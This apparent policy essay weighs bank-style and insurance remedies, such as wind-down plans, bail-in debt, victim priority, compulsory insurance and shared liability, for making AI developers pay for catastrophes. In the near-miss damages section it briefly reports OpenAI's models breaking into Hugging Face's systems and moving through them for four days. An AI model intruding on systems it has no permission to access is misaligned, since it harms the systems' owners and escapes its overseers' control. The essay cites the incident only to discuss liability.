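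The authors' suit against Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of how a court treats a claim that could ruin a developer, and Judge Alsup let it go ahead. But few people outside Anthropic would have suffered if the company had failed in 2025, because it had not yet promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars or sold shares to the public. A judge facing the same decision today would hear from many more people with something to lose.

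## Which bank remedies would work for AI developers

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tried to make it possible for a large bank to fail without a rescue or a wider crisis. They put the most important banks under stricter supervision, required them to have more funding that could absorb losses, and made them plan for their own closure. If something similar worked for AI developers, judges would have less reason to worry about wider damage when deciding whether to let a claim that could bankrupt a developer proceed.

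The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2021) evaluated the bank reforms and found that banks had become more resilient and easier to close, that the reforms had brought net benefits to society, and that markets seemed to find them credible. It also acknowledged that some gaps remained. The board had helped design the reforms, so it was partly judging its own work, but later studies of bond prices also found that lenders had become less certain that banks would be rescued.

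Hellwig (2021) was less impressed, arguing in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* that the problem "is still with us". Hellwig thought the board took too narrow a view of what shareholders' money does. A large cushion of it makes bankruptcy less likely, and it also spares a bank from having to shrink quickly after a loss. Shrinking quickly can spread the bank's trouble to others.

In the earlier model, extra capital raises A, the assets a company's owners can lose. A credible way to close the company lowers r, the chance that a rescue spares the owners. Bank rules affect c, the chance that the company has to pay at all, only indirectly, because officials who know a company can fail safely have less reason to shield it from claims.

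### The SIFI label

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking reform, automatically put the largest banks under stricter rules. AIG had shown that other financial companies could be just as dangerous, so the act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The council can label a company a systemically important financial institution, or SIFI.

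The council can apply the label to a company only if at least two-thirds of its voting members, including the Treasury secretary, agree that the company's financial distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability, according to the Federal Register (2026). The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets stricter standards for it. The council has applied the label to four companies, and all four have lost it.

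| Company | Labelled | How it lost the label |
|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | 2013 | Sold most of its lending business; released in 2016 |
| AIG | 2013 | Restructured; released in 2017 |
| Prudential | 2013 | Council found no significant risk; released in 2018 |
| MetLife | 2014 | Won in court in 2016; government dropped its appeal in 2018 |

MetLife, a life insurer, sued in January 2015. The court accepted that it was a financial company and therefore eligible for the label, according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016). But Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the decision because the council had broken its own published standards. In particular, the council had not analysed how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed’* (2016). It had also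 refused to consider what the label would cost the company.

A regulator that wanted to label an AI developer systemically important might have to meet a similar standard. It could use Anthropic's accounts to estimate how likely the company was to run out of money. Estimating how likely one of its models was to cause a disaster would be much harder, and a developer's lawyers could call any figure guesswork.

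The council has not designated a company since MetLife. Its designations committee is supposed to meet every quarter, but it did not meet once in the five years covered by CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). The council said this was because it had not selected any company for the committee to consider.

In March 2026 the council proposed making the label even harder to apply. It would first try to address a risky activity across the whole market and would single out a company only if that failed. It would also have to estimate how likely the company was to fall into distress and show that the benefits of the label justified the costs.

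Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) reports that the change would make it "all but impossible" to bring such companies under the Federal Reserve. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), which two other groups joined, opposed the change for much the same reason. FSOC was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

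AI developers fail a more basic condition because they aren't financial companies. Under eCFR's *§ 242.3 Nonbank companies “predominantly engaged” in financial activities*, a company generally counts as financial only if finance accounts for at least 85% of its revenue or assets. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling AI models, so the council couldn't label them unless Congress changed the law. The council can still study the danger and make recommendations, since its duties include risks that arise outside finance.

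A common objection to such a label is that a public list shows lenders which firms the government will save. In 1984, investors did bid up the shares of the eleven banks they thought the Comptroller's promise covered. But the SIFI label, unlike that promise, subjects firms to stricter rules.

Companies on the list behaved as if the rules cost them more than any implied guarantee was worth. General Electric sold more than $200 billion of lending assets before it asked for GE Capital's release, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Lifts Systemic Risk Tag on Slimmed-Down AIG* (2017). Prudential complained that being the only company left on the list would put it at a disadvantage. Lenders may still have seen a guarantee, but this suggests that being listed is unlikely to benefit a company overall if the rules cost it enough. If lenders already expect a rescue of OpenAI, as Leicht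 thinks some investors might, the company gets the benefit of being listed without having to follow the rules.

### Suppliers that banks depend on

Britain and the European Union have no 85% test for the technology companies that banks depend on. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that growing reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament then empowered the Treasury to designate a supplier as a "critical third party".

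The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026. They cover units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Three British regulators now jointly oversee the services these companies provide to the financial sector and check that the companies can manage and recover from disruption.

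The EU's version, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how regulators used these registers to identify the most important suppliers. One test is how easily firms could replace the supplier. In November 2025 the regulators named 19 companies, including the same big cloud providers, along with data-centre and network operators, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

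The British regulators can write binding rules for a designated supplier. European regulators mainly make recommendations, though they can fine a supplier that refuses to give them information or let them inspect it. The maximum fine is 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide sales for each day it refuses, for up to six months. For a company with OpenAI's sales of almost $50 billion a year, that would be about $1.4 million a day.

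Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon build AI models, but the regulators designated their cloud businesses. If a British bank uses Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud, the regulators oversee Amazon's ability to keep the service running. The designation doesn't cover how Anthropic trained or tested the model.

The Treasury could still designate OpenAI without a new law if enough banks came to depend on it. Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the government to designate AI providers as well as cloud companies, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). Lewis Silkin expects further designations (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

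These regimes suit AI developers better than the SIFI label because they aim to keep a service working rather than to keep a company able to repay its lenders. Registers like the European ones would also be useful outside finance, for example to show how many hospitals depend on one developer. But both regimes are too new to have much of a record, and neither would compensate a stranger harmed by a model.

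### Extra capital and bail-in debt

A bank's capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, can absorb losses because the bank never promised to repay it. International rules sort the most important banks into five groups and require them to hold extra capital worth between 1% and 3.5% of their risk-adjusted assets. Regulators keep the top group empty to discourage any bank from growing into it, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). A bank with $1 trillion of risk-adjusted assets would need another $10 billion of capital if it moved from the 2.5% group to the top group.

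The biggest banks must also issue long-term debt that officials can write down in a crisis (Jones, *Too-big-to-fail banks mostly a thing of the past, say regulators*). Using this debt to cover a failing bank's losses is called a bail-in. For example, if a bank with $100 billion of assets failed after losing $12 billion on bad loans, officials could write down this debt to help cover the loss.

| $ billions | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
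|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 88 | 88 |
| Deposits and other ordinary debts | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bail-in debt | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Value left for shareholders | 8 | −4 | 8 |

After the loss, the bank owes $4 billion more than it owns. Officials cancel the old shares and give new ones to the investors who held the bank's $12 billion of bail-in debt. Those investors now own a bank worth $8 billion, so they lose $4 billion. The depositors lose nothing, and the bank can open on Monday with as much capital as it had before.

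AI developers need capital for different reasons than banks do. A bank typically gets less than a tenth of its funding from shareholders, so a fairly small loss can ruin it. Anthropic has raised far more from shareholders than a bank of similar size would, and the stock market values it at more than $1 trillion. By banking standards it may already have plenty of capital, but a developer may hold too little of its capital in cash to pay a large judgment.

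A bail-in doesn't solve that problem, because it cancels a debt without bringing in any money. This is often enough for a bank, since depositors may leave their savings in place once they trust it again, but someone who has lost a home or a parent because of an AI developer's safety failure needs to be paid.

Damages also take much longer to calculate than losses on loans. Bank regulators can roughly estimate a bank's losses over a weekend, but a judge took more than four years to find BP grossly negligent. An AI developer could sell bonds that convert into shares if a court awards damages of more than, say, $20 billion. These bonds would give lenders a reason to care about safety from the start, but they might not help the company in the first months after an accident, when officials would be deciding whether to rescue it.

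Larger banks have to hold extra capital, which makes sense because a large bank's failure tends to do more damage than a small one's. Size is a less reliable guide to the harm an AI developer could cause, since a developer with few customers could still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Requiring the largest developers to hold more capital would offset the advantage they get from being more likely to be rescued, but regulators would need separate safety rules for dangerous models from small companies.

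### Where victims stand in the queue

When an American company goes bankrupt, lenders with collateral have the first claim on that collateral. Some other debts, such as recent wages and certain taxes, come next. People the company has injured usually rank below these, as ordinary unsecured creditors, alongside suppliers and most bondholders. The law already makes one narrow exception, giving some priority to people injured by drunk drivers.

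Suppose an AI developer has $100 billion of assets. It owes $60 billion to ordinary lenders and suppliers, none of whom have collateral, and $20 billion to investors in bail-in debt. A court then awards $120 billion to the victims of an accident, so the company owes twice what it has.

| $ billions received | Victims | Lenders and suppliers | Bail-in investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks equally | 60 | 30 | 10 |
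| Bail-in debt absorbs losses first | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Victims rank first | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Bail-in debt gives these victims only an extra $7 billion, because they share the benefit with the other creditors and the damages are so large. It would work much better after a smaller accident. If the court had awarded $35 billion, the shareholders and bail-in investors would have absorbed the whole loss and the victims would have been paid in full. Without bail-in debt that took losses first, the victims would have received about 87 cents on the dollar.

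A badly designed bail-in could hurt victims. The EU's rules for banks protect insured deposits, wages and some suppliers from a bail-in, but include no general protection for people the bank has injured. In principle, officials could turn those people's claims into shares, leaving them much like PG&E's fire victims.

Putting victims first would also give lenders a stronger reason to ask about safety. Suppose the accident in the example has a 1% chance of happening each year. If everyone ranks equally, the ordinary lenders lose half their money in an accident, so they need about 0.5% extra interest to cover the risk. If victims rank first, the lenders lose everything and need 1%. On $60 billion of debt, the difference would cost the developer $300 million a year. But halving the risk would then save the developer $300 million a year in interest, compared with $150 million under equal ranking.

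Ranking victims ahead of lenders works only if lenders can tell a careful developer from a careless one. It would also encourage developers to own as little as possible. A separate company already owns some of the Google chips that Anthropic uses, and other companies own many of the data centres it uses. Victims couldn't claim those assets, however high they ranked, because Anthropic doesn't own them. Lawmakers could extend liability to some of the owners, but then anyone who rented computers to a developer would have to worry about being liable for harm caused by its models.

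Even with these limits, changing the order of payment seems more useful for AI than bail-in debt alone. It directs more of the company's remaining wealth to the people the company harmed and doesn't require officials to guess the size of the damages over a weekend. However, it doesn't increase the total amount available to pay them.

### Did wind-down plans work for banks?

A wind-down plan, or living will, sets out how to close or restructure a company without stopping the services that others depend on. A bank's plan identifies those services, the subsidiaries that provide them and the cash each would need. It also lists contracts that might complicate the wind-down and businesses that another bank could buy.

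American regulators can reject a plan and penalize a bank that doesn't fix it. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of five large banks. When Wells Fargo's revised plan still fell short that December, they restricted its expansion until it produced a better one.

Two bank failures in March 2023 tested how useful such planning was. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion of assets and had filed its first plan three months earlier. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The FDIC took over the bank, and that weekend the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading.

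The guarantee did not cover shareholders or the parent company's bondholders, and the senior managers lost their jobs. A temporary bank under the FDIC's control kept accounts and payments working until First Citizens Bank bought most of the business two weeks later. Silicon Valley Bank was not important enough to be required to issue bail-in debt, so officials did not have a large amount of it to absorb losses.

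Credit Suisse was one of the global banks the reforms were meant for. Swiss officials had a plan to turn its bail-in debt into shares, but feared that using it could set off a wider crisis. Instead, they arranged for its rival UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion Swiss francs, with emergency loans from the central bank and a government guarantee against some of UBS's losses.

The Swiss regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds but left about 57 billion francs of other bail-in debt intact. The government's guarantee ended in August 2023 at no cost to taxpayers. In October 2025, a Swiss court ruled that wiping out the bonds had been unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

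In both countries, services continued and shareholders lost most or all of their money, a better result than in some earlier rescues. But the Swiss officials had money set aside for this purpose and still preferred a deal with public support. Having a plan gives officials another option but doesn't ensure that they will dare to use it.

### Running a model without its developer

A developer's wind-down plan could let another company run its models while courts dealt with claims against the developer. The developer would first list the customers who couldn't safely lose a model at short notice, such as hospitals, and agree on terms with a standby operator. If the developer collapsed, the operator would take over with a bankruptcy judge's approval. It would serve existing customers until they had switched to something else, but wouldn't train new models.

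If customers paid $2 billion a month for the model, and the computers and staff to run it cost $1.2 billion a month, the operator would have $4.8 billion left after six months for creditors, including victims. The old company would still be the defendant in every lawsuit, so nobody would have to drop a claim to keep a hospital's software working. The judge would need to ensure that the operator paid a fair price, because a low price would leave less for the victims, as some people injured by GM cars found in 2009.

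The first difficulty with using a standby operator is security, because giving it a copy of the model's weights creates another place to steal them from. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who steals them can run it without the developer's safeguards. A cloud company that already runs the model would be the safest choice because it wouldn't need a new copy.

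The cloud company would also need the right to keep using the model. American bankruptcy law generally lets a company that licenses software or trade secrets from another keep using them if the owner goes bankrupt and abandons the contract. That would probably cover a model's weights, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to repair the model or update its safeguards, so the plan would have to include that work.

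Criminals keep finding new ways to make models misbehave, so even an old model needs staff who know it to watch for misuse and update its safeguards. Those staff could find other jobs within days of the developer's collapse. Banks plan for this by arranging extra pay for essential staff who stay, and an AI developer could do the same for its security and safety teams.

Computers would be easier to keep than staff, as long as someone paid for them. In an American bankruptcy, suppliers usually can't cancel a contract just because the customer has filed, but they can expect payment for whatever the customer keeps using. PG&E arranged $5.5 billion of loans to keep operating while bankrupt. A disgraced AI developer that was losing customers might find it harder to borrow.

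Regulators could address this by requiring developers to keep six months of running costs, or $7.2 billion in the example above, in a separate account that only the standby operator could use. Anthropic could easily afford this after its share sale. Funding the account would cost much less than holding enough to cover every possible disaster.

A wind-down plan also needs to cover a model that is too dangerous to keep running. The operator might go back to an older version or give customers a competitor's model, but only if the replacement had been tested beforehand. For public services, Frazier suggests in The Fulcrum requiring providers to maintain processes that work without AI. If a hospital could still assign X-rays to radiologists by hand, officials could turn off the model without endangering patients, though the hospital would work more slowly for a few weeks.

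No American agency has clear authority to organize the handover. The FDIC can take over some failing financial companies, but eCFR's *§ 380.8 Predominantly engaged in activities that are financial or incidental thereto* applies a similar test, requiring at least 85% of a company's revenue to come from financial activities. A bankruptcy judge could approve the handover but would need expert advice on whether the model was safe.

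*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, from New Consensus, proposes a special receivership in which an official would take control of a failed AI company. Speculative investors would lose their investment, executives would have to return some of their pay, and the company's assets would become a public resource for research. The government would pay only for physical assets and proven intellectual property. This limit would keep the government from overpaying to rescue shareholders, but a low price could also leave less money for anyone with an unpaid claim for damages.

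A plan could also help a developer that still had money but wanted to stop for safety reasons. A reader commenting on the forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* doubts that shareholders would agree to a closure and worries that rivals would take the staff and technology. The reader suggests creating the option to close before selling shares to the public. It is too late for Anthropic to do that, although its founders still largely control the company. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public.

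### Would bank-style rules protect the biggest developers?

Researchers proposed borrowing from bank regulation well before the current boom in AI debt. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) suggests that frontier model developers could be required to spend proportionate amounts on safety research, much as banks set money aside for losses. It also suggests minimum public disclosures. Safety spending could prevent an accident, whereas capital can do so only indirectly. However, regulators would have to stop companies from relabelling ordinary product work as safety research.

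*Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests duties that grow with a company's systemic importance. A paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise favours regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual models, as American law often does in finance and insurance. A regulator that oversees the whole company doesn't have to rewrite its rules every time a new kind of model appears. It can also examine the company's debts and contracts, which a test of the model would not reveal.

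The main objection is that such rules could protect the companies they are meant to restrain. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take up 0.1% of revenue at a developer with $50 billion in sales, but 25% at a start-up with $200 million. Large companies can also afford to send more people to the meetings where officials write the rules.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a bank-style early warning system for AI, but accepts that this system could burden small developers and that the biggest developers could capture the regulator. It would put lighter duties on less important AI systems and make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI also says it doesn't want regulation to lock "today's industry structure into law". A leading company can easily say this, so the details of the rules it supports are better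 evidence of what it wants.

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog. According to Claims Journal (2026), it was unclear how the administration would fund it or what tests it would require. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, compared his own version to FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. A watchdog that relied on a few large developers for most of its budget might hesitate to demand anything they strongly opposed.

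However, bank rules don't always favour the biggest companies. A charge that rises with size makes growth more expensive. General Electric broke up its finance business partly to escape the SIFI label. Requiring wind-down plans only from the most important developers would also cost their smaller competitors nothing.

An emergency sale is more likely than a standby operator to entrench the biggest companies. When UBS bought Credit Suisse, Switzerland was left with one giant bank whose assets were about twice the country's yearly output. If Microsoft bought OpenAI's models in a crisis, the hospitals and banks that use them would keep access to them, but Microsoft would become even harder to replace. A standby operator with a six-month contract and no right to buy the models could provide the same service without making the next failure more dangerous.

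## Insurance, shared liability and larger damages

A government that wants to keep an AI developer in business will find it hardest to make the company pay just after a disaster, when it owes the most and its lenders are most worried. Some remedies avoid this problem by charging companies for taking risks, before anyone knows whether those risks will cause harm.

### How insurance can make a company careful

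Suppose a developer must carry $2 billion of liability insurance, and the insurer sees a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount. The insurer would expect to pay out an average of $20 million a year, so it might charge a premium of $30 million to cover that plus its expenses and profit. If better safeguards halved the risk, the premium could fall to $15 million, and the developer would start saving money immediately, even if no accident ever happened.

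Insurance also creates moral hazard, because the insurer now bears the first $2 billion of any loss. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the company was already taking too little care and the insurer can correct this. The insurer must be able to see how careful its client is, and the policy must be large enough that the insurer can't just wait for accidents to happen and set its premiums from them. Clear, strict liability also helps, because if claimants must prove negligence, an insurer may find it cheaper to help its client hide the evidence than to make the client safer.

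Trout thinks these conditions apply more to catastrophes that harm strangers than to faulty products, since customers already punish companies for faulty products. But companies wouldn't buy enough of this insurance voluntarily, because a company has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay.

Trout would therefore require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. With a captive, the money stays in the group and no outsider checks the parent's safety.

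Insurers could charge an important developer less from the start if they expected Congress to shield it from liability after a disaster, because an insurer pays only what its client legally owes. Expecting a government rescue should not lower the premium, because the insurer has to pay the victims whether or not the government saves the company's owners.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear plants already had liability insurance in 1979, but it didn't prevent the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island. Their insurer, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), now employs engineers who inspect plants, and it sets premiums based partly on what they find. Nobody knows how many accidents this insurance has prevented.

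Afterwards, the plants' owners realized that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. They also formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, which its customers own. An owner must belong to INPO to buy insurance from NEIL, and INPO's inspections affect the price.

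INPO relies mostly on pressure from other owners, but according to Trout, it once brought about the dismissal of a plant owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The owners' shared interest in their reputation can also discourage openness. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing details began to emerge, other owners pressed it to settle.

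Critical safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%, which Trout attributes partly to insurers. The regulator also deserves some credit, because it became stricter and can close a plant that ignores INPO. In *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, Gudgel (2023) similarly treats nuclear insurance as a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies.

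NEIL is an imperfect model for AI because, as ANI describes, it insures the plants' own property. A meltdown destroys the plant and harms its neighbours, so an inspection that protects the plant also protects the neighbours. But an AI model can help a criminal attack a hospital without damaging its developer's computers. A mutual insurer for AI developers would have to cover harm to third parties, which is harder to price.

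The mutual would also have few members. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, it would need twenty years to collect $20 billion. Its inspections might therefore be more useful than its money, if it were willing to refuse cover to a careless member. The other members might hesitate to refuse a company the whole economy depended on, so a regulator would have to be ready to act if the mutual didn't.

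### What insurers offered in 2026

Insurers spent much of 2026 preparing to cover less AI risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. One insurer's proposed wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover because of an accusation alone. Some insurers may never use these exclusions; AIG, for example, asked for the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

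A few specialists do sell AI insurance, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. One of them, Trout's employer, insures only companies whose AI agents pass outside tests every quarter. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of coverage by October 2025. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic paid to settle the authors' copyright suit, and less than 0.5% of what the Gulf oil spill cost BP.

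Insurers offer so little coverage partly because one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of their customers at once. They also can't easily see how a customer uses AI. CSIS recommends that governments license independent bodies to check this. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS report, developed the idea.

Experts disagree about whether the market will mature without help. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect it to develop as insurance against cyberattacks did. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance and found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure.

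Trout answers that cyber insurers have recently improved, and now scan their customers' systems continuously. He also notes that insurers have priced a new danger well in the past. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious nuclear incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, which proved much closer than the latest government report's estimate of once in 20,000 years. However, reactors changed slowly, whereas a new AI model may replace the one an insurer has just tested.

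Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for 6–10% of the sum insured. Trout expects that nobody would sell more than about $500 million of cover unless developers formed a mutual or the government forced insurers to share the risk. Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for one day. A premium that small might not change much at a company that size, but the company would find it hard to ignore an insurer that could stop it from operating by refusing to cover it.

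### Charging for the government's guarantee

For disasters too large for any insurer, Trout proposes that the government charge developers for the protection it would probably end up providing anyway. A developer would pay a fee before each large training run, based on the computing power the run would use and on how dangerous experts thought the resulting model would be. If the experts saw a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million, and halving the danger would save the developer $50 million.

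The fee is hard to set because nobody knows the real chance. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in a million, the fee could be $1 billion or $1 million. Trout would survey many experts, including the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts the others' answers. Answers that are more common than the group predicted earn more. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to be honest too.

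Developers would still want to understate the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee, although the developer might then gain by exaggerating the danger of its rivals' models. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The government has priced such guarantees badly in the past. It once charged nuclear plants a fee based only on their maximum power output, so careful and careless owners of same-sized plants paid the same. A badly priced guarantee could be worse than none, because the developer would be fully protected but would save nothing by being careful.

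Making developers bear part of the loss would help. CSIS describes an industry proposal in which each developer would bear roughly the first $500 million and an industry-funded pool would cover tens of billions more. Federal money would cover only losses beyond that. CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a scheme but wait for better data on AI accidents before setting the amounts.

The fee depends on possible harm rather than on what a court might award, so the expectation of a rescue or a liability shield should not reduce it. But the government would set the fee, and officials who want American developers to beat China's might keep it low. Publishing the survey results and the formula would at least make a discount easy to see.

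### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a disaster costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other developers should cover the rest. Riskier developers would pay larger shares. Each would then have a financial reason to watch the others, and they might agree on common safety tests or share tools that make models safer.

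Suppose developer A causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $200 billion. The other four owe the remaining $300 billion. D and E can't pay their full shares, so B and C have to cover the rest.

| $ billions | Share of the shortfall | First bill | Able to pay | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | 120 | 400 | 131 |
| C | 30% | 90 | 300 | 99 |
| D | 20% | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 10% | 30 | 20 | 20 |

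If this accident had a 1% chance each year, A's carelessness would cost B about $1.3 billion a year on average. Persuading A to halve the risk would save B about $650 million a year. The scheme wouldn't make A less careful, since A would still lose everything before its rivals paid anything.

The victims receive all $500 billion, compared with $200 billion without the scheme, but three of the five developers go bankrupt instead of one. Sacks argued that if one developer failed, others would take its place. That argument is much less reassuring if the others are failing too. Officials might suspend the bills or pay them with public money. The scheme could therefore make a rescue more likely, and developers that expected one would have less reason to watch each other.

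Spreading the payments over time would reduce this danger. If no developer had to pay more than $10 billion a year, E could pay its $30 billion in three years and B its $120 billion in twelve. Japan's other nuclear operators have contributed to the cost of Fukushima for years without failing together. But victims would have to wait for their money unless the government advanced it.

American reactor owners have had a similar duty to share each other's losses since 1975. Trout notes that they did not form a mutual insurer or an effective inspection body until after Three Mile Island, so the possibility of having to pay for a competitor's accident is probably a weak reason to monitor its safety.

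Friedman also suggests an exception that could let an important company avoid bankruptcy. A developer on the verge of a major safety breakthrough might be worth keeping in business, so its rivals could start paying damages before it ran out of money. But after a disaster, almost any developer could claim to be close to such a breakthrough.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's punitive damages would make a developer pay for a possible catastrophe after a small accident that it can afford. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer could pay only $200 billion of that. It could ignore the other $800 billion, which is an expected loss of $800 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance of first causing a $10 million accident. If a court added $8 billion in punitive damages after that accident, those damages would cost the developer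 $800 million on average, the same as the expected loss it could otherwise ignore.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is the kind of near miss that might qualify for larger damages. According to CSIS, the models moved through Hugging Face's computers for most of four days. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to strengthen defences, and OpenAI had not agreed. An ordinary lawsuit would cover only Hugging Face's losses, however much worse the incident could have been.

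American courts would probably not award $8 billion in punitive damages over a $10 million accident. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual damages, and this award would be 800 times as large. In 2007 it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, and nearly all of a catastrophe's victims would be outside it. Most states also allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something close to them.

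Trout also objects on practical grounds that juries would have to guess the chance of a catastrophe, so awards could vary wildly and developers might conclude that good lawyers were a better investment than safety. Legislators could help by setting the damages in a statute, as they did for copyright, because courts generally give them more freedom than they give juries.

A court could impose these damages while the developer was financially healthy and did not need a rescue. But a warning accident would have to happen first, and a victim would have to refuse to settle privately.

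### Taking back executives' pay

A government can rescue a company without protecting its managers' money. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Lehman had received about $1 billion from bonuses and share sales since 2000, and the top five at Bear Stearns about $1.4 billion. The executives kept this money when the banks collapsed, though they lost a great deal on the shares they still held.

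Bankers appear to take less risk when more of their own wealth is at stake. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied this in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), using banks in nineteenth-century New England. New laws there protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the change. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest when the wife was rich. A manager's wedding date probably had little other connection to how he ran his bank, so the comparison is close to an experiment.

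Modern banks can also recover pay when they are in no danger of failing. Wells Fargo's staff opened huge numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. After the scandal broke in 2016, the bank's board cancelled or took back about $69 million of the pay awarded to its former chief executive, John Stumpf. But it acted only after a public outcry, and a board that still depended on a famous founder might not act at all.

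American rules already make listed companies recover bonuses paid because of accounting errors, even if the executives did nothing wrong. A similar rule could make AI developers hold back executives' shares for several years and cancel them if a model caused more than, say, $1 billion of damage. If cancellation were automatic, nobody would have to prove that the executives had been careless. TEPCO's former executives escaped liability because nobody could prove that they had been.

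Very rich founders may not care much about losing some of their shares. Dismissal might worry them more, and at German banks it did more than penalties to curb risk-taking.

### Which remedies make developers pay first?

This ranking depends on whether a company pays before a disaster, when its importance can't yet excuse it.

| Rank | Remedy | When the company pays | How its importance could still help it |
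|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compulsory insurance | Every year | Insurers expect a liability shield and charge less |
| 2 | Government fee | Before each large training run | Officials set the fee too low |
| 3 | Punitive damages for near misses | After a smaller accident | Legislators limit the awards |
| 4 | Recovery of executives' pay | Executives lose pay after the disaster | The board or government protects a valued founder |
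| 5 | Shared residual liability | Rivals pay after the disaster | The government suspends the bills to save the industry |

Insurance ranks above the government fee because an outside insurer loses its own money if it charges too little, while an official who sets a low fee may face no consequences for years. Shared liability would rank higher if developers paid into a mutual insurer in advance.

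The two highest-ranked remedies would work best together, because insurance alone covers little. A $2 billion policy would pay for only 0.2% of a $1 trillion disaster, and no insurer yet sells that much coverage to an AI developer. A developer would pay in advance for damage above that limit only if the government charged it.
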